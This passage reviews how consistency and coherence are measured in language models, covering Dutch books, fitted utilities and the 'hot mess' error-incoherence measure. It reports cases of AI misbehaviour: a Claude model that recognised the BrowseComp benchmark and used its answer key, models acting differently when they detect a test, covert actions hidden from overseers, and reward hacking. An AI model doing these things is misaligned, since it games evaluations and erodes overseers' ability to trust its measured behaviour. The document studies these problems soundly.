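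A model can also learn to give one stock reply. This happened by accident in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), in which Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues had a Qwen maths model answer each training problem 32 times, took the most common answer as the label, and rewarded every run that matched it. At first, on two of three sets of training problems, the model improved about as much as one trained on the real answers. With longer training, its accuracy on new problems collapsed while its reward for agreement rose sharply. It had begun to write nearly random text, followed by the same final answer to almost any problem.

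*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a similar result. After training of the same kind, a small Qwen model answered 0 in every run, both to a question about dissolving sugar in water and to one about the top speed of a wheel. Its working nevertheless contained the correct answers, 68.4 grams for the first and a formula for the second. The agreement between runs therefore doesn't show that the model believed both answers were 0, nor do the wrong final answers show that it couldn't work out the right ones.

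An evaluator can easily detect a stock reply by asking questions with different correct answers and checking whether the model's answers differ too. A preference for one category can be harder to notice. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) asked seven older models to sort sentences from medical papers into four categories, such as direct causes and mere correlations. The models mostly did about as well as guessing. The researchers write that high consistency across paraphrases "would indicate robust causal understanding", but on 60% to 75% of the questions, depending on the model, the answers were consistent and wrong. The researchers took this as a sign that the sentences were ambiguous. Ambiguity may explain some of these errors, but a model that favoured one category would produce the same pattern without understanding anything about causes.

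The remaining case is a person who knows a fact but misunderstands an oddly worded question about it. An Australian asked to name her country's capital says "Canberra". If someone asks her which city it would not be untrue to deny is the capital, she may lose track of the negatives and say "Canberra" again, when the right answer is any other city. She still knows the capital but failed to parse the question, and she would probably correct herself if someone put it more simply.

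Inconsistency across wordings therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks knowledge either, though it is stronger evidence of that when the wordings are ordinary. Faghih and colleagues used ordinary rephrasings, so inconsistency in their test counts more against a model than inconsistency over a string of negatives. But their human reviewers judged only whether the wordings meant the same thing. Having people answer the same paraphrases would show how often someone who knows a fact still gets one wrong.

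### Tests and ordinary use

Reruns, paraphrases and added sentences all compare a model's behaviour in one test with its behaviour in another, but people who rely on the result usually want to know what the model will do outside tests. If the model can detect when it is being tested, its answers might agree perfectly within tests and still change in ordinary use.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, collect evidence that models notice when they are being tested. Anthropic reported one incident in which Claude Opus 4.6 was working on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. The model inferred from the unusually specific questions that it was probably taking a benchmark, guessed which one, found the answer key and used it. Anthropic also looked in a model's internal activity for signs that it recognised a test. It found them in about 26% of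 problems from a widely used coding benchmark and 16% of those in a test of destructive behaviour, but in less than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

A model can represent that it is being tested without behaving differently, so these percentages don't show how many results were affected. Work by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research comes closer to showing an effect. They trained models to take fewer covert actions, meaning actions that a model hides from the people overseeing it. The training reduced such actions in tests but also made the models more aware of their situation. Covert actions became more common when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and rarer when they inserted such reasoning. At least part of the improvement may therefore depend on the model recognising a test.

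Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of some behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in ordinary use. They prove that an average score can't reveal this difference. Suppose one model admits its mistakes in every test and never in ordinary use, while another admits them half the time in both. Both score 50% when averaged over equal numbers of test-like and ordinary conversations. An evaluator who used only tests would give the first model 100%, and would get the same score each time they reran the tests.

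A difference between a model's behavior in tests and in ordinary use can reverse a conclusion about safety. In an example that Vishwarupe and colleagues use, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the developer considers anything up to 10% acceptable. If the rate is 20 percentage points higher in ordinary use, the model schemes 25% of the time there, which is above the developer's limit. Running more tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

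Vishwarupe and colleagues propose estimating the difference by building a version of each task that looks like ordinary use and comparing the model's behaviour on the two versions. Independent raters first try to tell the versions apart, and evaluators then remove suspicious cues one at a time to see which matter. The design is sensible, but a model may notice cues that the raters miss. Some tasks, such as competition puzzles written for a benchmark, also have no ordinary version.

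The problem is less serious for claims about what a model can do. If a model solves a difficult problem without having found the answer somewhere, it can solve that problem, even if it recognised that it was being tested. But a claim that it usually tells the truth, or rarely hides its actions, is about what it will do when it doesn't think anyone is testing it.

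## Coherence and how it differs from consistency

Rerunning a question, paraphrasing it and adding sentences to it are all ways to check whether a model gives the same answer. Coherence is about whether different beliefs, probabilities, preferences, sentences or actions fit together, and the word means something different for each.

### Five senses of the word

Beliefs are incoherent if they can't all be true. Suppose Maria believes that every shop in her town shuts on Sundays, that the bakery is a shop in her town, and that the bakery opens on Sundays. Any two of these could be true together, but not all three. Her answers could still be consistent if she gave the same one every time somebody asked whether the bakery opens on Sundays.

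Probabilities are incoherent if some set of bets at those odds would lose money whatever happened. A forecaster who gives rain tomorrow a 60% chance and no rain a 55% chance has incoherent probabilities.

Preferences are incoherent if they run in a circle. Suppose Tom prefers a kayak to a parrot, a parrot to a horse, and a horse to a kayak. If he owns a horse, he will pay a dollar to swap it for a parrot, another to swap the parrot for a kayak, and a third to swap the kayak for a horse. He then has the horse he started with and three dollars less.

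A text is incoherent if its sentences don't connect, as in "The museum opened in 1902. Salmon swim upstream to breed. My cousin prefers tea." These sentences are still consistent, because they could all be true. A detective story can have the opposite fault if it reads smoothly but gives a suspect two incompatible alibis.

Conduct is incoherent if it defeats its own aims. The two copies of Gemini that moved disks back and forth in the Tower of Hanoi are an example.

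Researchers also use "coherence" more loosely. In the potemkin study, "incoherence" means a model's disagreement with its own earlier examples, and in one 2026 paper it means the share of error that comes from variance between runs.

A reasonable person can be coherent in one of these senses and not in another. Suppose a historian is 99% sure of each of 100 independent claims in her book. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so she believes every claim and also believes that the book contains a mistake. Those 101 beliefs can't all be true, yet her probabilities follow the rules of probability. Philosophers call this the preface paradox.

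### The sure loss, with numbers

A forecaster who is 60% sure of rain should regard 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Suppose the forecaster buys that ticket for 60 cents and also spends 55 cents on one that pays a dollar if it stays dry.

| Weather | Paid for both tickets | Collected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | $1.15 | $1.00 | −$0.15 |
| Dry | $1.15 | $1.00 | −$0.15 |

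If the probabilities were 60% and 25%, the seller would instead buy both tickets from the forecaster for 85 cents and collect a dollar. A set of bets that guarantees the forecaster a loss is called a Dutch book.

With probabilities of 60% and 40%, no opponent can guarantee a profit. Suppose an opponent buys *a* rain tickets and *b* dry tickets, where a negative number means selling. The profit is 0.4(*a* − *b*) if it rains and −0.6(*a* − *b*) if it stays dry. These have opposite signs unless both are zero, so the opponent can't be certain of a gain. Bruno de Finetti proved that, in general, a set of stated probabilities rules out a sure loss exactly when it fits some probability distribution.

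Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used this theorem to measure coherence. They gave 15 models a stock's past 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next return would fall in a certain range. They then computed the largest profit that an opponent could guarantee per dollar staked. In the rain example, this profit is 7.5 cents, because the 15 cents come from two one-dollar tickets. The profit also equals the smallest correction that would make the probabilities coherent, since lowering both by 7.5 points gives 52.5% and 47.5%.

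In one example, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33%, but gave the combined range 81.67% instead of their sum, 78.33%. Each number looks reasonable on its own, and the error appears only when someone adds the first two.

The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' accuracy differed much less, although the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

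GPT-OSS-120B also gave consistent answers that were incoherent. About 95% of its answers were identical in all five reruns, so random variation explains little of its incoherence. Irrelevant remarks from the user, such as "I'm feeling really optimistic about this," made its probabilities less coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar asked for all 14 probabilities in a single request, the incoherence almost disappeared, but people who ask separate questions in separate conversations don't get that benefit.

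### Mutual support and truth

Some philosophers hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. For them, coherence must involve more than freedom from contradiction. In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), Laurence BonJour compares two sets of beliefs. One contains "this chair is brown," "electrons are negatively charged" and "today is Thursday." The other contains "all ravens are black," "this bird is a raven" and "this bird is black." Neither set contains a contradiction, but only the second is coherent, because its first two beliefs together imply the third.

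BonJour therefore requires logical consistency and adds further conditions. A system of beliefs becomes more coherent as the beliefs in it support one another through more and stronger inferences. It becomes less coherent if it splits into unconnected parts or contains unexplained anomalies. On this account, a model that answered a thousand unrelated trivia questions without contradicting itself would have shown very little coherence.

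Even a tightly connected set of beliefs can be false. A conspiracy theory can explain all the available evidence, and even the lack of evidence for it, and a long novel can be free of contradictions without being true. Critics of coherentism argue that many incompatible systems could be equally coherent, and at most one of them can be completely true. BonJour replied that a system must also keep taking in observations and stay coherent over time, though he later gave up coherentism.

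Agreement is sometimes evidence of truth. The philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the example of unreliable witnesses who tell the same detailed story without having spoken to each other. The best explanation is usually that the story is true. Agreement between ten runs of one model is weaker evidence, because the runs share the same training and so aren't independent.

### Do "true" and "false" add up to one?

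Some researchers simulate public opinion with AI agents. Each agent receives a claim, its own previous probability for the claim and its neighbours' probabilities, and reports a new probability. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) tests whether such reports depend on which side of the question the agent is given.

The researchers rewrote each request to ask about the opposite claim. If the original claim was "the token is red" and the agent's earlier probability was 0.25, the new claim was "the token is blue" and the earlier probability was 0.75. They flipped the neighbours' probabilities in the same way and left the evidence unchanged. The probabilities the agent reports for the two claims should then add up to one.

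For Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, the paired probabilities added up to 1.18 on average across 2,304 situations from a running simulation. The average gap from one, ignoring direction, was 0.19, which would give an opponent a sure profit of about 9.5 cents per dollar staked. On 48 real fact-checking claims, the average sum was 1.19, but the average gap was 0.33. The gap was larger than the average sum suggests because some pairs added up to much less than one, partly offsetting those that added up to more.

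A more controlled test used 24 invented situations, each with exactly two possible outcomes, and added small models from Meta and Google. All three models failed, and the gap was two to ten times larger than the change caused by an ordinary paraphrase, so checking only paraphrase consistency would have missed most of the problem. Trouble with the word "not" can't fully explain the failures, because "red" and "blue" are both positive descriptions. Sampling noise can't fully explain them either, because Qwen gave the same number in all 80 reruns of each request when it could see the evidence.

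With evidence visible, though, about three-quarters of the pairs from Qwen and Llama added up exactly. These models have only three or four billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about leading models. Passing the test would also prove little, because a model that always answered 0.5 would get a perfect score.

Imel and Qi also tried a simple repair. If a model gives red 0.70 and blue 0.48, the second number implies 0.52 for red, and averaging 0.70 with 0.52 gives 0.61 for red and 0.39 for blue. The two numbers now sum to one, but the model hasn't changed. For any fixed pair of reports, this repair never increases the squared error averaged over the two wordings. But when they fed the repaired numbers back into the simulation, the final result beat the better of the two original wordings for only one of the three models.

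Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, goes further and defines understanding as the near-absence of sure-loss bets of limited complexity. The paper's experiments show why that definition is too generous. When Dragonevskiy trained a small Qwen model to avoid such bets, half the runs became coherent at the expense of the truth. Some collapsed to 50% for every claim, and others to extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but no longer tracked the facts. Rewarding accurate probabilities as well made training much more stable. Dragonevskiy accepts that coherence is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, which is a good reason not to call it understanding.

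Coherence within one question format also didn't guarantee coherence across formats. A larger, seven-billion-parameter Qwen model had almost no incoherence within a format. But when Dragonevskiy asked it about the same claims in Russian yes-or-no questions and English true-or-false questions, the difference between its answers allowed an average sure profit of 6.4 cents per dollar.

### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

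Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made the best-known claim that language models have coherent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%," and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, requiring them to answer A or B. They usually asked each question ten times and presented the options in both orders.

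They then looked for a set of numbers, called utilities, that would explain the choices. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 73% of the time. The researchers fitted the utilities to some of the choices and checked how well they predicted the rest. Circular preferences would make good predictions impossible, because no set of numbers can put a kayak above a parrot, a parrot above a horse and a horse above a kayak.

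The predictions improved as models became more capable, and circles became rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a circle, compared with the 25% expected if a model picked a fixed winner for each pair at random. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense" and become more coherent with scale. Some of the values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

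One objection is that the forced choice creates the preference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "no preference," it chose that option for every pair. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found a similar pattern. When allowed to, the 24 models it tested gave neutral answers to between 48.2% and 100% of questions about stated preferences, though some of those answers were "depends," which isn't the same as indifference.

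The other worry is that choices reflect the wording of the question or the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues varied how they asked the questions and found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each gave closely correlated utilities across seven languages and several framings, option labels and kinds of typographical change.

Option order did affect some choices. When choosing between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked whichever was listed as option A. But in either order, it took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues argue that always picking A is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Treating such cases as a 50–50 split made the utilities better at predicting other choices, which supports their explanation.

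This is a good reply about order and wording, but it doesn't remove the concern about forced choices. A model that always picked the outcome whose description came first in the alphabet would have no circular preferences, would keep its choices when the options swapped places, and would fit a utility function perfectly. A good fit therefore shows that the choices are orderly, but not that the order reflects anything the model values. The neutral answers aren't necessarily more revealing, though, because OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o to say that all lives are equal, and that training may not govern its other choices.

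Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best, for example by making a recession milder. Models put two versions of the same outcome in the right order about 97% of the time. The researchers then had models choose between each version and each of 30 unrelated outcomes. As the versions improve, a model should choose them at least as often over the same unrelated outcome. On average, this held across all seven versions in only 59.5% of cases.

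This test is strict, because one small dip makes a whole series fail, even though most series rose overall. It can also be too easy, because a model passes if it rejects all seven versions in favour of the rival, since its choices never dip. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, but its choices also changed unusually little from the worst version to the best.

Coherence didn't rise steadily with size among the three GPT-5.4 models. Without reasoning, the smallest scored 25.3%, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. All three did better when they could reason first, but the middle one still scored highest. Three models from one family aren't enough to overturn a trend across 23, particularly on a different test, but they show that a larger model isn't always more coherent in every sense.

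### Two older measures of coherence

Language researchers had already called automatic scores "coherence" before they compared those scores with what people thought or needed. Two cases from 2021 exposed a problem that still exists.

A topic model sorts a large collection of documents into themes and describes each theme with a list of words. A good list might be "apple, pear, plum, cherry." Asking people to judge thousands of lists is slow, so researchers measured topic coherence by how often the words occur near each other in a large body of text. A common formula is

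NPMI = log(P(*a*,*b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*))) / −log P(*a*,*b*)

where P(*a*,*b*) is the share of text passages that contain both words. If two words each appear in 10% of passages and both appear in 5%, the score is 0.54. If they appear together only as often as chance predicts, in 1% of passages, it is 0.

Researchers had checked automatic coherence scores against human judgement for older topic models, then used the same scores for newer models based on neural networks. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) repeated the check with one older model and two neural ones in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?: The Incoherence of Coherence*. People rated the models' word lists and tried to spot a word that didn't belong, such as "tractor" in a list of fruit. The automatic scores put one model ahead where the human judgements did not.

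Researchers have since moved towards methods closer to human judgement. Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, had language models do the rating and intruder tasks, and the models' judgements matched people's better than the older scores did. *ProxAnn* (2025) tests topics by how people use them. A person or a language model reads some documents from a topic, works out what they have in common and applies that category to other documents.

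The other measure is the shuffle test, in which a program receives a text and a copy with its sentences in random order and must pick the original. Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, trained a standard language model on the task and reached 97.8% accuracy. They doubted that this made the model a good judge of coherence, because a program might succeed just by detecting that original texts rarely begin with phrases like "He also."

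They proposed testing models without special training and shuffling larger blocks of sentences, so that most neighbouring sentences stay together. People still chose correctly about 95% of the time, while the models' accuracy fell from 94% to 78% as the blocks grew. *Rethinking Coherence Modeling* (Mohiuddin, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2021) found only a weak correlation between how well models do on ordering tasks like the shuffle test and how well they do in practical uses such as judging the coherence of summaries.

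Evaluators now often ask a language model to rate a text's coherence directly. In *G-Eval* (2023), an early version of this method, GPT-4 rated summaries for coherence and other qualities, and its ratings had an average correlation of 0.514 with human ratings. That was better than earlier automatic measures, but still far from good enough to replace human readers.

### Coherent choices, incoherent conduct

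A model can judge coherence well in others' speech without applying the same standard to its own. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" contains no contradiction, because it can rain without the speaker believing it. Yet the sentence is absurd to assert, a puzzle known as Moore's paradox. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Assertion and Belief* that 12 models generally rated such sentences as more sensible than contradictions and less sensible than ordinary sentences, as people do. The models also accepted them much more often when the speaker was only reading the first part aloud from a worksheet.

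The researchers then described a speaker who has evidence that something is true but believes it is false. When asked what this speaker could say, the models chose a plain denial of the claim. But when asked who might say the paradoxical sentence, they picked her, even though they had never chosen that sentence for her. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

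Preferences and conduct can differ even more sharply. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the utility-fitting method with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. Each task was a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Half the entries were for an outcome the model had ranked highly and half for one it had ranked low.

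If the preferences worked as goals, the models should have written better entries when the prize was an outcome they preferred. Judges who couldn't see the prize chose the entry written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after an added plea for effort won 76.8% of the time, so the models could write better. They also responded to some prizes, writing worse when winning would fund something harmful.

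A conscientious translator might work equally hard whatever the prize, and that wouldn't make her incoherent. But if the models' choices revealed real aims, as the utilities seem to suggest, the models passed up an easy way to advance them. Averaging the 94.4% and the 51.2% would give a coherence score of about 73%, which wouldn't accurately describe either the models' choices or their work.

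## The "error-incoherence" measure and the dispute over its name

Tests of preferences and bets compare a model's answers to different questions, but in *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured "incoherence" by asking one question many times and comparing the responses with a reference answer. They defined incoherence as the share of the model's error that varies from run to run. They used this measure to ask whether advanced AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a goal that nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" with no consistent goal. Critics objected that the measure had little to do with coherence, and the researchers began calling it error-incoherence.

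### The survey behind the idea

One of the researchers, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, had proposed the "hot mess" idea in a 2023 blog post responding to the fear that a superintelligent machine with slightly wrong goals would pursue them single-mindedly, for example by overthrowing governments to make more paperclips. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that this fear assumes machines become more coherent as they get more intelligent. He doubted that they do, because people are intelligent and often sabotage themselves.

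He tested the idea with 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 living things, people, organisations and machine learning models. Five people ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. Among living things, organisations and models alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

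The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed wildly about coherence, perhaps because the question combined three descriptions of it: how well a single fixed goal explains the entity's behaviour, how well that behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. Someone who plays the cello, breeds dogs and runs a bakery, for example, has no single goal but doesn't necessarily undermine herself. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and added that people may judge behaviour incoherent because they don't understand it. He wrote that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones, but that people understand less of what crows do.

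Sohl-Dickstein concluded that people should worry less about a superintelligence pursuing the wrong goal. A discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* on the forum LessWrong included the objection that this conclusion needs another premise, that an agent can harm only agents less coherent than itself. That premise is false, since a large company with quarrelling departments can still put a well-run corner shop out of business. He had allowed for something similar in his post, suggesting that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If capability doubles while that fraction falls from 80% to 60%, the agent becomes 50% more effective.

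### Splitting error into bias and variance

The bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy has an error that is all bias. If its readings also scatter around that value with a standard deviation of one kilogram, the average squared error is 2² + 1² = 5, and variance makes up 20% of it. Hägele and colleagues apply the same split to a model's answers:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

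The sums run over all the questions in a set, so questions with a lot of error count for more.

An evaluator can apply this to multiple-choice answers by writing each answer as a row of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others (one-hot format). The squared distance from the label is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one, because two of the wrong answer's numbers are off by 1. Averaging the rows over many runs gives the model's average answer. The bias term is the squared distance between this average and the label, and the variance is the average squared distance between each run's answer and this average.

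A model that always chooses the same wrong option has a variance of 0, so its error-incoherence is also 0. If a model is instead right 90% of the time and chooses each of two wrong options 5% of the time, its error is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Its average answer is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), so the bias term is 0.1² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.015. The remaining 0.185 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.185 / 0.2 = 0.925.

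When all of a model's wrong answers to a question are the same option, its error-incoherence on that question equals its accuracy, *p*. The error is 2(1 − *p*) and the bias term is 2(1 − *p*)², which leaves a variance of 2*p*(1 − *p*). Dividing the variance by the error gives *p*. A model that is right 90% of the time therefore scores 0.9, and one that is right 10% of the time scores 0.1.

With one-hot answers, the variance also equals 1 minus rerun agreement. In the example with two wrong options, agreement is 0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.815, and 1 − 0.815 = 0.185. Error-incoherence therefore compares how much a model's answers vary between reruns to how often they are wrong, and it can rise because the model is wrong less often. The table shows two invented models answering 100 questions. They differ only in that the larger one has learned the answers to 18 questions that the smaller one always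 got wrong.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions always right | 60 | 78 |
| Questions always wrong in the same way | 20 | 2 |
| Questions right 90% of the time, with errors split between two options | 20 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 78% | 96% |
| Rerun agreement | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| Error-incoherence | 8.4% | 46% |

The larger model's answers are exactly as consistent as the smaller one's, but its error-incoherence is more than five times as high.

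### The version the researchers mainly used

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a different formula, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They asked the leading models to give a probability for each option instead of picking one, so that the responses could reflect uncertainty. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, averaged over runs. To find a model's central answer, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities for each option across runs and rescaled the results to add up to one. Bias is how far this central answer is from the right answer, and variance is how far the runs are from the central answer.

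Suppose a question has two options, and a model gives the right one a probability of 90% in one run and 50% in another. The central answer gives the right option 75%. The average error is 0.40, of which 0.29 is bias and 0.11 is variance, so error-incoherence is 28%.

For Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the researchers recorded a single letter from each run. A wrong letter gives the right answer a probability of zero, which has no logarithm, so they added 10⁻¹² to every probability. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out that the central answer then puts almost all its probability on the option the model chose most often. If that option is correct, the bias vanishes and the formula counts all the error as variance, however rarely the model answers wrongly.

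The table gives the results of both formulas for a single question with one-hot answers.

| How the model answers | Squared error | KL |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses evenly among four options | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Right 40% of the time, otherwise one wrong option | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise one wrong option | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise one of two wrong options | 0.925 | 1.00 |

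Hägele and colleagues also calculated the squared-error version and report that the trends look similar. But the two formulas give the guesser very different scores. Random guessing isn't the consistent pursuit of anything, yet the squared-error formula counts half of the guesser's error as bias, because an even split between four options is far from the label. Both formulas also give the guesser a lower score than a model that is right 90% of the time, so a high score doesn't mean that a model is unreliable.

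### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

The researchers ran their experiments in the summer of 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. They used MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They ran each question 30 times, three times with each of ten different sets of example questions in the prompt, so the runs weren't pure repetitions.

They also ran 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench 30 times each and recorded which automated tests the model's code passed. For a single automated test, the error-incoherence again equals the pass rate. Over many tests, it is the chance that a failure picked at random would have been a pass in another run. A programmer can use it to judge whether trying again is likely to help.

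Other questions concerned safety, such as whether a model would want to avoid being shut down. Some were multiple-choice. For the open-ended ones, the researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how widely the lists were spread. These questions had no label to compare answers with, so the researchers could measure variance but not how much of any error it accounted for.

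Hägele and colleagues found that a model's errors were less consistent on questions it reasoned about for longer, and on programming tasks in which it took more actions. This held for every leading model they tested, and they call it their most robust finding in a later version of their blog post.

One LessWrong commenter thought the result was obvious, because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. But under the squared-error formula, a model's score on a question falls as its accuracy falls, provided its wrong answers stay divided in the same proportions. The models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longer, so lower accuracy alone doesn't explain the rise in their scores. On quick questions, a larger part of the error came from answers that were wrong in the same way each time.

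Some of those answers may have been right. The researchers assumed that every label was correct. If a label is mistaken and a model gives the right answer in all 30 runs, the formula counts those answers as pure bias. This would affect quick questions most, because a good model makes few real mistakes on them.

Difficulty could also explain why length and inconsistency go together, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. They split the 30 runs at the median length. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors were much less consistent in the longer half.

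*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, also on LessWrong, offers a different explanation for this. A short argument may support only one or two of a question's options, while a long one can make more of them look plausible. Longer runs would then end in more varied answers because of how the questions are written, and the result would reveal little about the models. The correlation would still be real, so an unusually long run would still be a good reason to check the model's answer by running it again.

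The paper contains better evidence on whether reasoning for longer causes the inconsistency. Developers provide a setting for how much a model reasons. When the researchers raised it, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning itself made errors less consistent, error-incoherence should have risen. When nobody controls the length of a run, a long run may instead be a symptom of something else, such as the model getting stuck.

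### Larger models and the synthetic optimiser

The results for model size are mixed. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by the length of the largest Qwen3 model's reasoning. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate in every group. Their errors were more consistent on the easiest questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the researchers describe this last trend as noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's larger Llama 3 models were no less consistent than the smaller ones on the hardest group.

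Whether larger models score higher or lower than smaller ones also depends on the formula. When *An Investigation of Model Coherence* measured these model families again, the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models had higher error-incoherence than the smallest. But on each of four alternative measures, the largest model in every family scored lower than the smallest. The invented pair of models in the table shows how this can happen. A model that stops making its consistent mistakes is left with the inconsistent ones.

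Hägele and colleagues found a clearer effect of size in an artificial task. They trained small transformers, with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. They then ran each network for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points and measured how far it ended from the lowest point. Larger networks ended closer, and bias shrank much faster than variance as size increased. The researchers interpret this to mean that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

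The networks ran at temperature 0, so each would follow the same path every time from a given start. Variance here comes from differences between starting points, but the word has a different meaning in the chatbot experiments. The smaller networks also tended to get stuck on the way to the target. They were consistently far from it because they couldn't follow the path, and nothing suggests that they were heading for a different target.

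The last experiment tested ensembling, or averaging the probabilities from several runs. Using 320 runs of o4-mini on each GPQA question, the researchers found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs averaged, while bias stayed the same, as statistical theory predicts. If a model has a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, its error-incoherence is 75%. Averaging ten runs cuts the variance to 0.03 and the error-incoherence to 23%. The total error drops from 0.4 to 0.13, but most of what remains is consistent. Someone who took consistent error as a sign of a wrong goal would have to say that averaging made the system look more misaligned, although the model is the same.

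### From varying answers to the absence of a goal

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably do so in ways "that do not correspond to pursuit of any stable goal". What they measured was variation around a label. Getting from there to the conclusion takes at least five premises:

1. The label stands for a goal that the developer wanted the model to have.
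2. A model with a stable goal of its own would produce the same outcome in every run.
3. If most of the error is variance, the consistent part is too small to worry about.
4. The model behaves in ordinary use as it does in tests.
5. The pattern will continue in much more capable systems.

MMLU and GPQA mostly test knowledge. A model that always gives the same wrong boiling point for a chemical has a false belief, or something like one, and its developer would not suspect it of having a bad goal. Consistent errors on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of a bad goal, and inconsistent errors are equally weak evidence against one. The safety questions are more relevant to a model's goals, but they rely on its self-reports.

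A stable goal doesn't always lead to the same behaviour either. One LessWrong commenter pointed to games in which the best strategy is to randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who only wants to beat a clever opponent should choose unpredictably, and an evaluator who labelled "rock" as the correct move would record a lot of variance. Hägele and colleagues could answer that they measure outcomes, and that a player with a stable goal will keep winning. That answer works when the evaluator measures the outcome the player is pursuing.

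A high share of variance also doesn't mean that a model has little consistent error. Suppose model X has an error of 0.5, of which 80% is variance, and model Y has an error of 0.01, all of it bias. Y looks like the misaligned system when judged by error-incoherence, even though X's consistent error is 0.1, ten times Y's.

To support the extension to more capable systems, the researchers argue that language models aren't naturally optimisers, meaning systems that steer towards a fixed goal. Of all the ways a complicated system could change over time, only a tiny fraction optimise a fixed goal, so developers would have to work hard to produce one. But the same is true of systems that write grammatical English. Developers do work hard to make models complete long tasks, and the argument gives no reason to expect that effort to fail when training them to write grammatically succeeded.

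Hägele and colleagues also say their conclusion would not hold for a model trained on an objective that differs from what its developers want. Developers sometimes create this mismatch, for example by rewarding code that passes the tests when they want code that works. The researchers believe their tasks were largely free of this problem. Where it exists, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve, because the other kinds of error will shrink towards zero. Their reasoning implies that such models would consistently pursue the wrong objective. They therefore recommend more research on badly specified goals and on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its developers score it.

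### The charge of equivocation

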